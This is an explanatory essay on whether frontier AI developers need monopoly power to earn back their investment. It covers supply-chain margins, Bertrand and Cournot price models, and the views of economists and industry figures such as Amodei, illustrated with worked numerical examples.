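# Do AI companies need monopoly power to earn back their investment? The argument, the market evidence and the record of earlier technologies

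## What AI companies sell, what it costs them, and what monopoly power means

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models and sell the use of them. A model is a program that developers train on enormous amounts of text and other data, rather than write line by line, so that it can answer questions, write software or carry out longer tasks. Frontier developers are the few companies whose models are among the most capable available at the time.

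Customers pay these companies in two main ways. Some subscribe to a product such as OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. According to TechSpot, ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, but only about 50 million of them pay. Other customers, mostly businesses, connect their own software to a model and pay by the token, a unit of text that is usually a short word or part of one. Both groups are buying inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests.

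Training and inference both need very large amounts of computing capacity. Narayanan and Kapur's *Up the Stack* cites projections of $4–8 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Economists, investors and lawyers disagree about whether the sellers can earn that back while competing, or only if one of them comes to dominate. They disagree partly about who in the industry gets paid for what, and partly because they sometimes mean different things by the same few economic terms.

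### One dollar through the supply chain

The company that sells an AI product often doesn't own the model or the computers it runs on. Suppose a law firm buys a research application built on another company's model. The application's maker pays the model developer for tokens. The developer rents computing power from a hyperscaler, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that runs very large data centres, or from a smaller specialist. The data centre company buys chips, mainly from Nvidia, which designs them and pays the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them.

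No public accounts show the whole route, but the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?*, pieced together an estimate from company filings and a model of his own. He assumes an application with a gross margin of 40%, gross margin being the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. His figures imply roughly this split of the customer's dollar:

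| Layer | Receives | Passes on | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 100 cents | 60 cents | 40 cents |
| Company running the model | 60 cents | 36 cents | 24 cents |
| Cloud company | 36 cents | 8 cents | 28 cents, before the cost of chips |
| Data-centre landlord | 8 cents | 3 cents | 5 cents |
| Electricity supplier | 3 cents | – | 3 cents |

The cloud company's 28 cents look generous only because the cost of the chips has not yet been deducted. CoreWeave, one of the specialists that rent out AI chips, had revenue of $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and recorded $1.89 billion of depreciation and amortisation, mostly the falling value of ageing equipment. Its operating profit was 6% of revenue, and interest payments turned that into a net loss. If CoreWeave's proportions held for the 36 cents in the table, about 19 cents would go on equipment.

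Much of that money ends up with Nvidia. In the quarter to late October 2026, it had revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Its net profit was 56 cents per dollar of sales. At that gross margin, if Nvidia had supplied all 19 cents' worth of equipment, it would have kept about 14 cents and passed 5 to its own suppliers. TSMC, its most important supplier, had a gross margin of 59.9% in 2025, according to Suzuki Shoten's *Decomposing the AI Value Chain in the Agentic Era*. Splitting Infinity's *Economic futures for LLM inference* calls this end of the chain a "serial monopoly", in which one dominant seller after another adds a markup.

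Tunguz warns that his estimate is subject to considerable error. It also uses the average price across CoreWeave's existing contracts, about $9 a year per watt of capacity, while new multi-year contracts were going for $20 to $25. The model-running company in his estimate charges its customers only $15, so at the new prices it would lose money unless it charged more or produced more answers per watt.

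His model also leaves out a frontier developer's largest cost, which is developing the AI model itself. OpenAI's leaked accounts are a better guide to that cost. They come from audited documents that the Financial Times verified, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Republic World's *Leaked OpenAI Financials Reveal $34 Billion Spend and Massive Annual Losses* puts the company's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion. For each dollar of revenue, OpenAI spent 57 cents on "cost of revenue", chiefly the computing that answers requests, 44 cents on sales and marketing, and $1.47 on research and development. Microsoft, its main hyperscaler, received $17.2 billion from OpenAI that year, Quartz (2026) reported, or $1.32 for each dollar that customers paid. Investors covered the gap between OpenAI's spending and its revenue. Some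 of the money reaching suppliers therefore comes from investors for now, and a supplier's high profit does not show that final buyers already pay enough to support it.

One company can operate in several layers. Google sells applications, trains frontier models, rents out computing and designs its own chips. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) treats those chips as an entry into a market that Nvidia had almost to itself.

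### Fixed cost, marginal cost and the short life of a model

A fixed cost stays the same however much a company sells, while marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, use this distinction to classify a developer's costs. Pre-training, the long first run that produces a general model, is a large fixed cost. Fine-tuning, the further training that fits a model to a particular use, is a smaller fixed cost for each use. Inference, which is running the model to answer requests, is a variable cost, and each request costs little. The more requests a developer sells, the lower its training cost per request, an effect economists call economies of scale. OpenAI's accounts show this effect. Its research and development spending more than doubled from 2024 to 2025 but fell from $2.11 to $1.47 per dollar of revenue.

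The same computing can be a marginal cost to one company and mostly a fixed cost to another. A developer that rents computing by the hour pays more when it answers more requests, so its rent is a marginal cost. The cloud company mostly uses that rent to recover what it has already spent on chips and buildings, and only its electricity cost, 3 of the 36 cents in the table, clearly varies with use. A developer that signs long contracts takes on some of this fixed cost. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports from the company's filing that Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic will owe most of the committed amount regardless of demand. The filing also shows why a developer signs such contracts, since capacity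 rented at short notice cost Anthropic significantly more.

A frontier model earns money for only months because a rival or the developer itself soon releases a better one and customers switch, whereas a railway company can use its track for decades. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, examined GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model from August to December 2025. They estimate that OpenAI took in about $6 billion over those four months and spent about $4 billion on inference, leaving about $2 billion in gross profit. That was less than the roughly $5 billion it had spent on research and development in the four months before the launch. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the base model within three months. Sevilla and colleagues compare frontier models to "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure", whose value the owner must extract before something better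 arrives.

Their calculation is rough, as they acknowledge, because no clean rule assigns research spending to a single model, and some of the spending on GPT-5 will also benefit later models. But a developer that stopped spending would soon be selling an outdated product, so development is a fixed cost that doesn't vary with sales but recurs with every generation of models.

Spending on computing for frontier systems has also been growing. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that it roughly tripled each year over the decade and a half before they wrote. A simple calculation in *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* shows how such growth affects a company's finances. With a gross margin of 50%, a developer can use half its computing to serve customers and the other half for research, and the income from customers covers both. Suppose it will need three times as much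 computing next year, and wants to spend as much on research this year as it will spend on serving customers next year. Research alone would then take one and a half times all the computing it has now. The company would have to borrow or raise money even though every request it answers is profitable.

### Market power and a normal return

Market power is a firm's ability to keep its price above marginal cost without losing all its customers. Firms have it in different degrees, and even a corner café has a little. A monopoly is a single seller, or one so dominant that rivals hardly limit its price. An oligopoly is a market with a few sellers, each large enough to affect the price.

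A market is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply it at a lower total cost than two or more firms could. Goldstein and Salib write this condition as C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2), where C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, and Q1 and Q2 are any split of that quantity between two firms. High fixed costs with low marginal costs can produce this result, since a second firm has to pay the fixed cost again. Whether frontier AI meets the condition is disputed.

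Investors judge a company's profit against its cost of capital, the yearly return they require for the risk they take. A company that earns exactly this makes a normal return, and anything above it is an excess return. A company can report a profit every year and still earn less than its cost of capital. Airlines typically make net margins of 2–4%, which Narayanan and Kapur describe as often below the cost of capital.

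In an invented example, a developer spends $1 billion on a model that will sell for one year before a better one replaces it. Over that year, customers buy 500 million units of a million tokens each, and each unit costs the developer $2 in computing. For simplicity, customers buy the same amount at any price discussed here.

If the developer charges the marginal cost of $2, it covers its computing bill but loses the whole $1 billion. At $4 it recovers the $1 billion but earns no return on it. Its investors put up the money a year earlier and require a 10% return, so they need $1.1 billion, which takes a price of $4.20. That price is more than double the marginal cost and gives a gross margin of 52%, yet the company makes only a normal return. At $5 it would earn an excess return of $400 million. A firm with fixed costs has to charge more than marginal cost to break even, so a price above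 marginal cost or a healthy gross margin does not prove monopoly profit.

If a second developer trains an equally good model for another $1 billion and takes half the customers, each firm sells 250 million units and must charge $6.40 per unit to make a normal return. Supplying the market now costs $3 billion, where one firm would have spent $2 billion, so this is a natural monopoly by the cost test. Even so, both firms can recover their costs if customers will pay $6.40 and neither firm undercuts the other. If the market doubles, each firm sells 500 million units and needs only $4.20. One firm could still serve everyone for less than two could, but the first firm can now repay its investors at the old price even with a competitor.

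A price war might make it impossible for a developer to earn back its investment. Goldstein and Salib imagine one factory able to make all the ping-pong balls in the world. If a second firm builds another, competition forces both to sell at marginal cost, unless they illegally agree on prices, and neither recovers the cost of its plant. Because the balls are identical, the slightest discount wins every customer. The same would happen to the two developers in the example above if buyers saw no difference between their models and could switch at no cost. To avoid this, a developer needs at least some customers to have a reason to stay when a rival charges a little less, but it does not need to be alone in the market.

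### Two forms of the claim and three positions

The claim that AI companies need monopoly power has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, only a single dominant seller can recover its costs. In the weak form, sellers need enough market power to price above marginal cost and cover their fixed costs with the difference. The weak form nearly follows from arithmetic for any firm whose unit costs do not rise as it sells more. Three or four sellers could satisfy it at once, so three developers all earning normal returns would refute only the strong form.

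Much of the dispute comes from confusing the weak and strong forms of the claim. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* quotes David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia, who wrote that "without a monopoly or oligopoly" businesses with high fixed and low marginal costs almost always see prices fall to marginal cost. That is the weak form, since an oligopoly would be enough, but a reader who remembers only the word "monopoly" will take it for the strong form. Cahn was also writing about rented chips, not models.

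Definitions can cause the same mistake. Goldstein and Salib say that market power occurs when one firm or a handful of firms controls the whole market. Three frontier developers automatically have market power under that definition, but they might have none under the definition based on price if their models are interchangeable.

There are three separate questions about any company in the chain: whether it recovers its costs, whether it earns more than its investors require, and whether it does so as the only seller. Nvidia's accounts suggest that it currently earns more than its investors require, while it is unclear whether most frontier developers will even recover their costs.

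There are three competing views of how the developers' investment could pay off. The first is that monopoly is needed, because rivals with near-identical models will cut prices to running cost until only one is left. The second is that a few competitors can earn enough, since, as Sevilla and colleagues point out, profits are often high in oligopolies, where buyers have few alternatives. The third is that models will become commodities, interchangeable goods that buyers choose on price, and that the profit will go elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapur expect it to go to products built on top of the models, while Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* raises the possibility that it will go to the hyperscalers.

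## The case that only a monopoly can repay the investment

The argument that only a monopoly can repay the AI investment joins a fact about costs to a theory about prices. Its strongest form has five steps:

1. A frontier developer spends a huge fixed sum on a model before it sells anything, and within months it must spend again on the next one.
2. Rival models are close substitutes, and customers can easily switch between them.
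3. Companies that sell the same thing undercut one another until the price reaches marginal cost.
4. At that price, customers pay for the computing that answers their requests and contribute nothing to the fixed cost.
5. Developers with close rivals therefore never recover their fixed costs, and only a developer without close rivals gets its money back.

OpenAI's accounts support step 1. Step 3 comes from economic theory and dates back to a nineteenth-century book review that discussed the sale of spring water. Step 4 follows by arithmetic if every request costs about the same to serve.

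### A price war between identical sellers

In 1838 the French economist Augustin Cournot described two owners of identical springs competing for the same buyers. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand attacked the analysis in an 1883 review, reprinted in English in *Cournot-Bertrand Debate* (Magnan de Bornier, 1992). Bertrand wrote that whatever price the two owners share, either can lower it a little, attract almost all the buyers and double his revenue if the other lets him. The other then has the same reason to go lower still, and Bertrand saw no limit to the fall. Magnan de Bornier argues that Bertrand had misunderstood Cournot, and that twentieth-century economists built the model of price competition that now carries Bertrand's name. In that model, the price stops falling at marginal cost.

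Suppose two firms, A and B, have each spent 100 developing identical models, and each unit of use costs 1 to supply. Each of 100 customers buys one unit a year and will pay up to 5 for it. If A had the market to itself, it would charge 5, take in 500, spend 100 on supply and be left with 300 after paying for the model. If both firms charge 5 and split the customers equally, each is left with 100.

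Then A cuts its price to 4.90. All the customers move to A, whose profit rises to 290, while B sells nothing and loses the 100 it spent on its model. B responds by cutting its price to 4.80, wins all the customers and makes 280. A then goes to 4.70, and the cuts continue. The table gives the profit, after the fixed cost, at several of these prices.

| Price | One firm serves everyone | Each firm, if they split the customers |
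|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 300 | 100 |
| 4.00 | 200 | 50 |
| 3.00 | 100 | 0 |
| 2.00 | 0 | −50 |
| 1.50 | −50 | −75 |
| 1.00 | −100 | −100 |

At any price above 1, a firm can win every customer with a tiny price cut, and it earns more that way than by splitting the market. Below 3, two firms that split the market no longer cover their fixed costs, and below 2, even a firm with every customer loses money. The firms keep cutting anyway, because each has already spent its 100 and cannot get it back by refusing to sell. At 1.50 each firm loses 75, but one that cuts to 1.40 loses only 60. When the price reaches 1, each firm has lost its whole 100, and neither has a reason to change its price, since charging less would lose money on every unit and charging more would lose every customer.

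In Bertrand's model of price competition, a single competitor is enough to bring the price from the monopoly level down to marginal cost, and further competitors make no difference. Economists call this result the Bertrand paradox.

So far the example shows two firms failing, but one can succeed as a monopoly if firms look ahead. If B expects a price war, it will not spend 100 on a model, and A can go on charging 5. Goldstein and Salib make the same point about their ping-pong-ball factory, which other firms would have little reason to copy.

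### What the result depends on

The model assumes that products are identical, customers switch freely, each firm has enough capacity to serve everyone, and the firms do not expect to compete with each other again. Fairly modest departures from these assumptions can allow both firms to recover their investment.

Suppose customers switch firms only if they save more than 1, because they prefer the way one model writes or have built software around it. Both firms charge 3 and break even. To win B's customers, A would have to charge less than 2. It would then earn less than 100 above its running costs from all 100 customers. It already earns 100 from half of them, so it has no reason to start a price war.

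Limited capacity has a similar effect. If each firm has only enough computing for 60 customers and B charges 1, A can charge 5 and still sell to the 40 whom B can't serve. A then earns 160 more than its running costs, so the price does not stay at 1. The economist Francis Edgeworth, who raised this point in the nineteenth century, found that prices might keep rising and falling without settling.

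Firms that compete year after year also have a reason to avoid price cuts. A firm that cuts its price from 5 to 4.90 earns 390 above running costs in the first year, but next to nothing afterwards if its rival responds with a price war. A firm that stays at 5 earns 200 every year and has earned more in total by the end of the second year. If the competition has no known final year and the firms care enough about future income, they can keep prices high without making an agreement.

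Narayanan and Kapur acknowledge that sellers usually escape the paradox in one of these ways, but they consider AI inference an unusually pure case of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all stayed at the frontier with models that perform similarly, and hundreds of public benchmarks let buyers see this. Developers also face similar costs. Routing software, which sends a request to whichever company's model the customer chooses, removes most of the trouble of switching. Developers have no local monopolies like those of railways that ran the only line in a district. Narayanan and Kapur also think developers could not quietly cooperate to keep prices up, because cheaper models just behind the frontier would undercut them.

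Their case is weakest on capacity. They accept that computing may be scarce now but expect the shortage to pass. While it lasts, no developer can take on all of a rival's customers, so the price war in the example can't continue to its end. Their argument is explicitly about a later, more settled market, so high margins during a shortage would not refute it.

### Monopoly as the reward for innovation

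The price war is between two finished models that never improve. In an older argument, monopoly profit is the reward for taking the risk of developing something new. The economist Joseph Schumpeter made the best-known version of this argument in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He held that the most important competition comes from new products and methods that destroy the old ones, a process he called creative destruction. Some protection from imitators, such as patents or secrecy, may be what persuades a firm to make a long and risky investment.

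The venture capitalist Peter Thiel, an early backer of OpenAI, turned this into advice for founders. In September 2014 *The Wall Street Journal* printed an extract from his book *Zero to One* under the headline "Competition Is for Losers". NBR's *Competition is for losers* (2014) summarised the message as saying that anyone who wants to create and capture lasting value should look to build a monopoly. Law & Liberty's *A Grand Confusion of Language and of Understanding* finds the essay close in spirit to Schumpeter, even though the essay never mentions creative destruction.

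Thiel recommends market power, although his slogan sounds like the strong form of the claim. He defines a monopoly loosely, as a company whose product is so much better than the rest that customers have no close substitute. He contrasts this with perfect competition, in which "all profits get competed away". Mises Wire's *Peter Thiel on Monopoly and Competition* points out that perfect competition is a textbook world of tiny, identical firms that earn no economic profit. Most industries lie somewhere between that world and a single seller. Thiel also writes that each successful company "earns a monopoly by solving a unique problem", in a passage reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Competition Is for Losers*. Several AI developers could do that at the same time by solving different problems.

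In 1992 the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt made creative destruction into a mathematical model of economic growth. Firms in the model spend money on research in the hope of inventing a better product. A successful inventor has a monopoly on the improved product until somebody else improves on it again. If the monopoly earns a profit of π a year, investors require a yearly return of r, and better products arrive at an average rate of λ a year, the invention is worth

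V = π / (r + λ)

The more research other firms do, the higher λ becomes and the less today's invention is worth.

To apply the formula to firms A and B, suppose A develops a model that every customer values at 2 more than B's, and B has already cut its price to 1. A can charge just under 3, serve everyone and earn about 200 a year above its running costs. With a required return of 10% and one better model a year on average, A's lead is worth 200/1.1, or about 182, well above the 100 that the model cost to develop. If better models arrive twice a year, the lead is worth 200/2.1, or about 95, and A would have done better not to develop the model. Google arguably overtook OpenAI's GPT-5 after a little over three months. If that is typical, λ would be about 3.5 better models a year.

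A developer can therefore recover its costs despite a rival and a fierce price war over older models, if its lead is large enough and lasts long enough. It needs only a temporary monopoly over the improvement. Goldstein and Salib apply the model this way when they suggest that today's AI market may be close to ideal for innovation, with roughly four firms earning high profits at the frontier and followers who soon compete those profits away. They also credit Aghion and Howitt with showing that innovation peaks at a "sweet spot" of moderate competition. The two published that finding later, in a 2005 paper with other economists. In the basic 1992 model, stronger competition simply makes inventing less rewarding.

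### Who makes the argument about AI

Few writers defend all five steps for AI, and those who come closest mostly conclude that the developers will fail. In CleanTechnica's *The Big Problem For AI Companies*, the site's editor, Zachary Shahan, argues that several chatbots do essentially the same thing and that their makers have no real hope of a monopoly. If one company raises its price, or starts to charge at all, its users can go elsewhere. Shahan concedes that the company that lasts longest might eventually win, but asks how much money the companies will have spent by then.

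The finance writer Dan Davies is more guarded. *Portents Of Doom* (DSHR, 2026), a blogger's running list of signs that an AI bubble is about to deflate, quotes him doubting that the pricing power behind a 60% gross margin is sustainable "indefinitely". He points to price-sensitive business customers, large fixed costs and rewards that go to the dominant player.

The blogger jerryz does not accept that a price war in AI will end with weaker firms leaving and the survivors raising prices again. He sees the structure of the market as the problem and expects much of the value to go to customers, infrastructure and distribution.

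In *The Intelligence Consolidation*, an essay from early 2025, tmychow expects the industry to shrink to a few survivors, mainly because of the rising cost of training rather than price cuts. If developers kept increasing the scale of training at the same pace, a frontier training run in 2028 would need a data centre costing $152–304 billion. Even the lower figure would have taken all of Microsoft's cash and a year of its free cash flow. tmychow compares this with chipmaking, where 26 manufacturers could make advanced chips in the early 2000s, three could in 2020, and only TSMC is now at the frontier.

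Investors have since been more willing to pay than that essay predicted. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, estimates in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* that the five largest hyperscalers will spend over $1 trillion on AI across 2025 and 2026. Rising costs may still force some developers out, but at least three remain at the frontier.

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, whom Goldstein and Salib set out to rebut, also expect concentration. They reason that a large developer can spread its training costs over more requests, and that more users supply more data to improve the model. A monopoly could emerge in this way even if two or three developers were able to earn back their investment, so the argument does not establish that developers need a monopoly to do so.

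Narayanan and Kapur accept the argument up to step 4 but disagree with what follows. They think companies could escape the price war either by gaining monopoly-like control of the market, which they consider unlikely, or by selling products built on top of the models, since customers find those products harder to replace than the models themselves.

Other writers attribute the belief in monopoly to companies and investors without sharing it. BIS says that the investment race "may be partly driven by the perception" that a few firms with superior technology will end up dominating. This belief can make heavy spending rational for each firm even when it is wasteful for the group. In the example with firms A and B, a sole survivor charging 5 would earn 400 above its running costs in a year. If four equally matched firms each stake 100 on being that survivor, each has a one-in-four chance of earning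 400. That chance is worth 100 on average, so the bet is fair, but three of the four will lose their stake, and together they spend 400 to produce what one could have produced for 100.

A BIS working paper, *The AI investment race* (2026), models the boom as a contest of this kind for a few dominant positions. Calibrated to company accounts and disclosed deals, the model implies that firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, or about three times if demand responds less to price. Because the paper assumes that the winners take most of the revenue, its estimates indicate how much firms would overspend if AI were such a market, or if they behaved as though it were, but not whether it is one.

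Some critics go further and describe monopoly as the plan. O'Reilly (2024), in *AI Has an Uber Problem*, wrote of a Silicon Valley "race for monopoly", and American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) develops the same comparison with the ride-hailing company Uber. Uber lost $33 billion between 2010 and 2022. In 2016 its passengers paid only 56% of what their rides cost, and investors covered the rest while cheaper competitors went out of business. Uber could later raise fares and cut drivers' pay because no new competitor was likely to appear. American Affairs claims that OpenAI has always aimed for similar dominance and that both companies knew investors would reward it. But the essay describes the industry that OpenAI hopes to exploit as "oligopolistic", so its argument doesn't require a single seller.

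Investors' bets don't clearly show whether they expect one AI developer to win or several. The investment firm Sequoia has backed OpenAI, xAI, SSI and several other developers, as tmychow notes. An investor would spread its money this way if it expected several developers to prosper, or if it expected a single winner but couldn't pick it. A leaked 2023 memo from the French developer Mistral pitched the prospect of several winners, claiming that "an oligopoly is shaping up".

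Shahan and American Affairs start from much the same premise, that AI developers cannot make large profits without dominating the market, but they predict different outcomes. Shahan argues that no developer can achieve dominance, so investors will lose their money. American Affairs argues that companies and investors will pursue dominance, so the public should worry about market power as well as losses. The five steps alone support neither prediction, because they cover what repayment would require but not whether anyone can achieve it.

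### From close substitutes to a single seller

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which does not strictly follow from step 2. It is plausible that models are close substitutes, as step 2 claims, but Bertrand's result is about identical products. When products differ slightly, competition pushes the price close to marginal cost but not all the way down to it. Whether the small remaining margin is enough to cover the fixed cost depends on how many customers that cost is spread across.

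If n firms each spend F on a model and split Q units of sales equally, each needs a margin of nF/Q per unit to break even, leaving aside the return that investors require. In the example F and Q are both 100, so one firm needs a margin of 1, two firms need 2 and four need 4, the most that customers will pay above the running cost. The weak form of the claim is only that the margin must be above zero. The strong form also requires that competition between two firms would push the margin below 2. With 1,000 customers instead of 100, two firms would need a margin of only 0.20, and a slight preference for one model over another might be enough to protect that margin.

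Defenders of the strong form can answer that the fixed cost will rise as the market grows. If each new generation of models costs ten times as much and brings in ten times as many customers, the two firms still need a margin of 2. The argument then depends on development costs growing as fast as sales, an empirical claim that Bertrand's theory can't establish.

The recurring cost in step 1 also supports the strong form less than it seems to. It makes a price war harder to survive, because each firm must find another 100 for its next model while earning almost nothing on the current one. But it also gives newcomers a chance to enter with every generation. A developer that has outlasted its rivals must soon replace its model, and a newcomer can try to build a better one. To keep charging 5, the developer must win each time or convince every newcomer that entering would start a price war.

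Step 5 has another gap, because a seller without close rivals may still have rivals. One developer might have the best model for programming and another the best for legal work, and each could charge its own customers more than marginal cost. Early in 2025, tmychow found some sign of such niches on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet led in programming, while Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 led in translation and law. Leads could also be brief, since half the models that reached the overall top five in the same data stayed there for three weeks or less.

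## The case that a few competing companies can earn enough

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects a few frontier developers to share the market and all make money. In August 2025, he said on John Collison's podcast Cheeky Pint that three to six companies could build frontier models and had enough capital to keep going. In February 2026, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he put the number at "three, maybe four".

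Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that monopolies such as Facebook usually come from network effects, which make a product more useful as more people join. He thinks AI is more like cloud computing, where a few sellers survive because entry is expensive. A new company with $100 billion would still have to match the skills of the established companies, and its entry would lower the profit margins that attracted it. He said margins in such industries are not astronomical, "but they're not zero".

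Amodei has an obvious interest in giving this answer. Anthropic was raising money from investors when he gave both interviews, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes him on the "incredible amount of commercial pressure" it was under. A company that predicted its own monopoly would also attract regulators, and Amodei joked that his lawyers never want him to say "monopoly". He gave real figures for Anthropic's revenue in both interviews, but his examples of what a model costs and earns use made-up numbers, and he declined to give Anthropic's own. Most of the argument is textbook economics, though, which anyone can check independently.

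### How many firms can break even

Amodei had in mind the Cournot equilibrium, a textbook idea named after the economist whose analysis of two spring owners Bertrand attacked. In Cournot's model, firms choose how much to sell, and their combined output determines the price, as *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) explains. Selling more lowers the price a firm gets for everything it sells, so it stops expanding before the price falls to marginal cost.

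Suppose the price is P = a − bQ, where Q is the total that n identical firms sell, a is the most that any customer would pay, and b is the amount by which each extra unit lowers the price. Every unit costs c to supply. For a firm already selling q units, one more unit brings in P − c but takes b off the price of the other q. The firm stops expanding when the gain equals the loss, at P − c = bq. Since Q = nq, it follows that

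q = (a − c) / (b(n + 1))

P − c = (a − c) / (n + 1)

and each firm's profit before its fixed cost is

(a − c)² / (b(n + 1)²)

Suppose a is 140, c is 40, b is 1, and each firm has a fixed cost F of 400, which includes the return its investors require.

| Firms | Units each firm sells | Price | Each firm's profit before fixed cost | After fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 90 | 2,500 | 2,100 |
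| 2 | 33.3 | 73.3 | 1,111 | 711 |
| 3 | 25 | 65 | 625 | 225 |
| 4 | 20 | 60 | 400 | 0 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 56.7 | 278 | −122 |

Four firms exactly break even, each charging 20 more than marginal cost. None of them can earn more by changing only its own output. Selling 21 units would lower the price to 59, and selling 19 would raise it to 61, but the firm would earn 399 either way. A fifth firm that foresaw the result in the last row of the table would stay out, which is Amodei's point about newcomers. In Bertrand's model, if any two of these firms competed, each would lose the whole 400.

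*Luck Out or Outpay?* (2025), which studies private sellers competing with a public service, finds that a few firms that compete by choosing how much to supply (Cournot competition) can earn a profit even when their marginal cost is zero. As more firms join, total supply rises and the price falls.

The number of firms that can break even is (a − c)/√(bF) − 1, rounded down, so it falls as the fixed cost grows relative to the market. If the fixed cost in the example were 1,600 instead of 400, two firms would each earn 1,111, too little to cover it, while a single firm would earn 2,500. The strong form of the monopoly claim would then be true even without a price war.

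As with firms A and B, the outcome therefore depends on whether sales grow as fast as the cost of training. Amodei thinks revenue can keep up. He told Collison that when a model costs ten times as much to train, a pharmaceutical company often considers it worth about ten times as much. He was extrapolating from only a few years, in which Anthropic's revenue had grown roughly tenfold a year.

### Scarce computing and the risk of a glut

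It is reasonable to assume that developers choose quantities, because they have to arrange computing capacity long before they sell it. Amodei says that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two. Developers can change their prices whenever they like, but by the time they set them, they have already decided roughly how much they can sell.

Suppose each of the four firms has secured enough computing for 20 units. The marginal cost of 40 consists of 30 for computing, which the firms now owe whether or not they use it, and 10 for electricity and other running costs. A firm that cuts its price from 60 to 59 can't serve the extra customers it attracts, so it earns less on the same 20 units. If it raises its price to 61, customers want 79 units in total and its rivals supply 60, which leaves it 19. It then earns 969 above its running costs, compared with 1,000 at a price of 60. The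 price therefore stays at 60, six times the running cost, even though the firms are free to undercut one another.

Computing does seem to be scarce. Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that computing costs a developer about $10–15 million a year per megawatt. He said that price has started to rise because almost anyone can make money by renting computing and running a freely available model on it. He also said Anthropic's revenue per megawatt had reached as much as $50 million.

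But the owners of computing capacity can charge more when it is scarce. Dylan Patel thinks OpenAI and Anthropic might have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt to secure 70% of the world's computing in 2028. In the example, if more expensive computing raised marginal cost from 40 to 60, three firms could break even instead of four.

A glut would be more damaging. Suppose each firm had built capacity for 45 units because it expected demand that never came. At a price of 10, customers want 130 units, and any three of the firms can supply 135. A firm that charges more than its rivals can therefore lose every customer, as in Bertrand's model, and the price falls to the running cost of 10. That leaves nothing to cover training or the computing that the firms have committed to, so each firm loses 1,750. With a smaller surplus, the price might rise and fall without settling at the running cost, as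 Edgeworth described.

Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if he bought $1 trillion worth of computing for a year and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy. He said he therefore buys less than his forecasts of AI progress might justify. But one careful buyer can't prevent a glut of computing, and Amodei suspected that some competitors did not understand the risks they were taking.

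Unlike most manufacturers, an AI developer with spare computing capacity can use it for research. In Amodei's illustration, a company pays $100 billion a year for computing. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half to train new models, so it makes a profit of $50 billion. If customers want only half as much, revenue falls to $75 billion. Serving them then takes $25 billion of computing, and the company can use the rest for research. It loses $25 billion that year, but it doesn't have to dump the spare capacity on the market. A developer has no reason to sell computing for less than it is worth to its own researchers, which puts a floor under the price. The floor would be low in a severe glut, because each extra dollar of research adds less than the one before.

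The company in this illustration makes a profit whenever its gross margin, here 67%, exceeds the share of its computing that goes to research. Dwarkesh Patel objected that nothing keeps that share at 50%, and that if AI is improving quickly, a company should forgo the profit and put more into research. Amodei replied that raising the share from 50% to 70% would give researchers only 1.4 times as much computing and produce a slightly better model, so the money would be better spent elsewhere.

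His answer works if a slightly better model attracts only slightly more customers. If most customers switch to whichever model is best, a small improvement is worth a great deal, and every developer has a reason to outspend the others. Amodei accepts that companies will compete to push research budgets up. The Cournot calculation leaves this out because it treats the fixed cost as given. The three firms in the table could each spend their excess return of 225 on more research, cancel out one another's efforts and end up with only a normal return, even though prices would still be well above marginal cost.

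### Differences and temporary leads

Amodei also expects developers to keep some pricing power because he thinks their models differ more than cloud services do. He says models have different styles and strengths even within programming. On Cheeky Pint he joked that sitting in a room with nine other people who have similar brains does not make him a commodity. Collison added that a business may prefer the way one model answers its customers without knowing why.

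Economists can add such differences to Cournot's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) does this for AI companies, using a number that is higher when their products are more similar and competition is more intense. In the four-firm example, if each unit a firm sells lowers its own price by 1 but each rival's price by only 0.5, seven firms can break even while still charging 60. This is partly because a wider choice of models raises total sales from 80 units to 140.

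The evidence on how much competing models differ is mixed. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) studies how developers divide their investment between abilities such as mathematics, coding and science when they all compete on the same tests. It finds that their models have become more alike in what they do well, while usage has spread across more developers. Usage may have spread because customers see differences that the tests miss, or because they see so little difference that they are happy to try any developer's model, which would push prices down.

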